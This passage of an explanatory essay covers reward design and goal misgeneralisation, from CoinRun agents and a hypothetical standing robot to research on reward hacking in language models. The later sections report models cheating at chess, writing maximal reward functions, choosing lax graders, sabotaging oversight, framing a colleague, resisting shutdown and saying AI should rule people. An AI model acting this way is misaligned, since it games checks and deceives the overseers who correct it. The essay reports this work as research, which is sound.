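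They then moved the coin to random places the character could reach. The character still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. During training, "go right" and "get the coin" had always earned the same reward.

The character sometimes touches the coin by accident on its way, so its success rate needs to be compared with a baseline. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline that ignored the coin got it in 55.50 per cent. This small difference could have come from the trained agent's greater skill at surviving.

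Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the second network that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but all 114 times the character reached the wall, it ran through and kept going. The policy had learned the wrong goal of going right, while the critic had learned a different wrong goal, being at the wall.

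Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined the internals of a CoinRun agent and found evidence that it didn't represent the coin. The reward depended on the coin throughout training, but could be obtained without recognising it. The agent resembles the standing policy that has no measurement of height.

Training on more varied levels greatly reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In another replication, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level.

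### Straight legs on a slope

Suppose a robot trains only on flat floors and learns to get its feet underneath it, straighten its legs and hold its ankles at right angles. This is a good way to stand on a flat floor, but if the robot does the same thing facing down a slope, its body leans forward by the angle of the slope.

The robot described earlier topples if it leans forward more than about 8 degrees with its joints held still. It would therefore stand with a slight lean on a 5-degree slope and topple on a 10-degree one.

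The next table compares three things the robot might have learned, assuming that it has the strength and skill to carry them out.

| What the robot learned | Flat floor | 10-degree slope | Beside a 0.8 m box | Sitting on a high bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the head | Stands | Stands | Climbs onto the box | Stands up, perhaps on the bench |
| Balance on the feet | Stands | Stands | Stands on the floor | Gets off and stands |
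| Straighten the legs | Stands | Topples | Stands on the floor | Stretches out its legs and stays seated |

The bench gives clearer evidence of goal misgeneralisation than the slope, because a robot that smoothly stretched out its legs and stayed seated would be competently doing the wrong thing. Toppling on the slope would not be enough for a diagnosis, since a clumsy robot that had learned to balance might topple too.

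Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to make this distinction. They use a system's path to estimate the probability that it was heading for some goal rather than following a fixed rule from what it sees to what it does. They tested this on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of goal-directedness was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so it couldn't yet be used to determine what a humanoid has learned.

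A perfect reward would not prevent the problem. On a flat floor, the true reward r\* would give the maximum score to all three rows of the table, so the reward would not favour one over another. In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a character for reaching a yellow line in a maze. This reward was correct, but it did not distinguish pursuing the colour from pursuing the shape. When they then offered the character a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

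Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation produce different returns. A robot that kneels on a box under a head-height reward is hacking the reward, and its return is high. If the robot instead stays on the bench with its legs out, it has misgeneralised its goal and gets a low return even under the reward that trained it. Checking the return would therefore reveal the misgeneralisation, but only if the designer thought to test the robot on a bench.

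### One problem or two

One response is to treat the reward and the learner as separate problems, a division that Hubinger and colleagues introduced as outer and inner alignment. Turner's later essay quotes Paul Christiano, whose work on human comparisons was discussed earlier, describing a two-step strategy in which the designer first develops an objective that captures what people want, then builds a system that adopts it. For the robot, this would mean writing an adequate reward for standing and then making sure that the trained policy pursues it.

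Turner thinks that this makes the task harder. The first step requires a measure that stays accurate even when a very capable system searches it for errors. The second step creates such a system, because a robot that cares about its score for standing, unlike one that cares about standing itself, has a reason to look for postures that fool the scorer. Turner would therefore have the designer ask which training would produce a robot that cares about standing. The reward used in that training doesn't have to state the goal fully, just as a chisel, in Turner's comparison, doesn't have to look like the statue.

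Some reward functions for real robots fit this description. HumanUP's, for example, includes a torque penalty that rises steeply to refine a movement the robot has already found. Potential-based shaping also rewards a robot for raising its head without making height part of the goal.

Rewarding the wrong thing still trains the wrong behavior. If a room contains a box and the reward is head height, training strengthens climbing whether or not the robot aims for a high score. Turner's objection is strongest for systems capable enough to search for flaws in their own evaluation. It gives the designer of a standing robot little reason to tolerate flaws in the reward that the robot can find by ordinary trial and error.

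The two-part division also helps the designer diagnose failures. If the robot kneels on a box, the designer should examine the reward. If it sits on a bench with straight legs, the reward may be fine, but the training conditions may be too narrow. Using the division this way doesn't assume that a perfect reward is possible or that the robot should care about reward.

### Reward design as a field

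Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wants many more people to work on designing reward functions. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically has a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, with the rest on how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change to the reward can transform the result. If a program gets −1 instead of +1 for winning a board game, it learns to lose.

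Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with two rules, a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying. In practice they are the same rule, even though the first sounds much better, because the code can penalise only the lies it detects. Similarly, a penalty for leaning on a wall applies only when the contact sensors register the leaning, so a robot that leaned on the wall with a part of its body that had no sensor would not be penalised.

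Byrnes is mainly concerned with future systems that have general intelligence and learn mostly by reinforcement, and he wants to know which rewards would lead them to care about people. He regards the human brain as evidence that such rewards exist. In his account, innate drives act as the brain's reward function and lead, at least sometimes, to compassion and respect for norms. This account depends on a disputed theory of the brain, and Byrnes acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much the brain uses reinforcement learning.

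In a reply to *We need a field of reward function design*, a reader doubts that a very capable system could safely maximise any single number, however clever the formula. The reader sees the reward as one part of a larger design that also includes earlier training, limits on the environment and tools for inspecting the network. The standing robots offer modest support for this view, since HoST failed on most surfaces when trained without an upward pull to help it.

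Researchers already study reward design more than Byrnes's textbook comparison suggests. Work on shaping goes back to the 1990s, and Knox and colleagues' eight checks are a practical guide to finding mistakes. But most of that work is about whether a reward ranks behaviour correctly or helps a robot learn. Much less of it is about how a system trained on the reward will behave in unfamiliar situations, which is the gap Byrnes wants to fill.

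### Wider effects of a flawed reward

Researchers can use language models to test whether learning to exploit one reward changes behaviour elsewhere. They call it *emergent misalignment* when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model deceptive or harmful in unrelated situations.

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, trained models to imitate 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 kinds of task. In each dialogue, a user sets a task and explains how they will score the answer, and the assistant gives a poor answer that scores well. The researchers removed examples with harmful or dishonest content. After this training, GPT-4.1 tried to cheat in 94 per cent of chess games. It also tended to choose graders who would overlook poor work, and when asked to write its own reward function, it often wrote one that gave the maximum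 score.

These results are some of the clearest signs of a model seeking reward for its own sake. GPT-4.1 also became more likely to resist being shut down and to say that AI should rule over people. But the models learned by imitation rather than reinforcement, and the tasks were simple. Training on the coding examples alone didn't cause this wider misbehaviour.

Reinforcement learning has given mixed results. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to hack about 80 per cent of the time in training. It scored 0 per cent on their main test of misalignment, but was more likely to sabotage oversight than it had been before that training.

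In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce an Anthropic experiment in which reward hacking had led to broad misalignment. They trained four open models on programming problems with three available cheats. When the prompt described the cheats, the average rate of misaligned behaviour across the tests was between 4.0 and 6.4 per cent in four runs from the main experiment, and reached 8.6 per cent in a separate comparison of prompts. When the models had instead learned about the cheats from specially written documents, the rate was between 5.7 and 12.8 per cent.

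Much of this came from one test, in which a model working as a trading assistant can benefit by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. One model framed the colleague in 65 per cent of trials, but its rate of misaligned answers on a standard set of questions about its views was only 2.5 per cent. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the models hacked consistently but were not consistently misaligned.

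Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no misalignment beyond the reward hacking itself. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a more varied set of exploitable coding tasks, without telling them about the exploits beforehand. Both models learned to hack, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. But their scores on six tests of misaligned behaviour stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed one of the tests both before and after training.

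The models also didn't seem to have acquired a general drive for reward. In one maze task, they could have gotten more reward by finding and exploiting the file that contained the reward function, but they often didn't look for it. Yudelson and Ivanov think that training taught the models particular tricks, much as Turner's account of reinforcement would predict. They acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a more general tendency.

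In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) provide the most direct evidence that the reward alone doesn't determine the wider effects of training. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that a model could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned than models trained on a version with the loopholes closed. But when the rewards stayed the same and only the training prompt changed, to describe cheating as acceptable, the models cheated and their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

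Jose and Stastny also tried to achieve this in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model's statements about hacking became more favourable, but learning to hack then made it more misaligned than it did without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them. A model's statements about its values can therefore be a poor guide to how later training will change it.

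This experiment used one model and one set of problems, and another AI model judged the results. Golechha and colleagues had less success with similar instructions, and on two of their tests they saw the most misalignment with these instructions. The evidence suggests that flawed rewards could cause wider harm, but not that every model that games its tests will become dangerous. It also has little bearing on a standing policy, which has no concept of cheating to generalise from.

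### Choosing a reward for the robot

Given this dispute, the training conditions matter as much to the designer of a standing robot as the reward formula. The four-part rule described earlier, which checks the feet, other contacts, the torso and the head, describes standing better than head height does. But on a bare, flat floor, both rewards could strengthen the same habit of straightening the legs. The next table shows what each choice could produce if the robot gets enough help to learn from the four-part rule.

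| Reward | Trained on a bare, flat floor | Trained with slopes, benches and boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Head height | Stands, but may rely on straight legs | Copes with slopes, but learns to climb onto boxes |
| Four-part rule | Stands, but may rely on straight legs | Learns to stand on its feet in each setting |

A designer who expects the robot to leave the bare room should change both the reward and the surroundings, then test the robot on a surface it never met in training. If the designer changes only the reward, the robot may still topple on the first slope it meets, and changing the surroundings alone gives a head-height reward more opportunities to strengthen the wrong behaviour.
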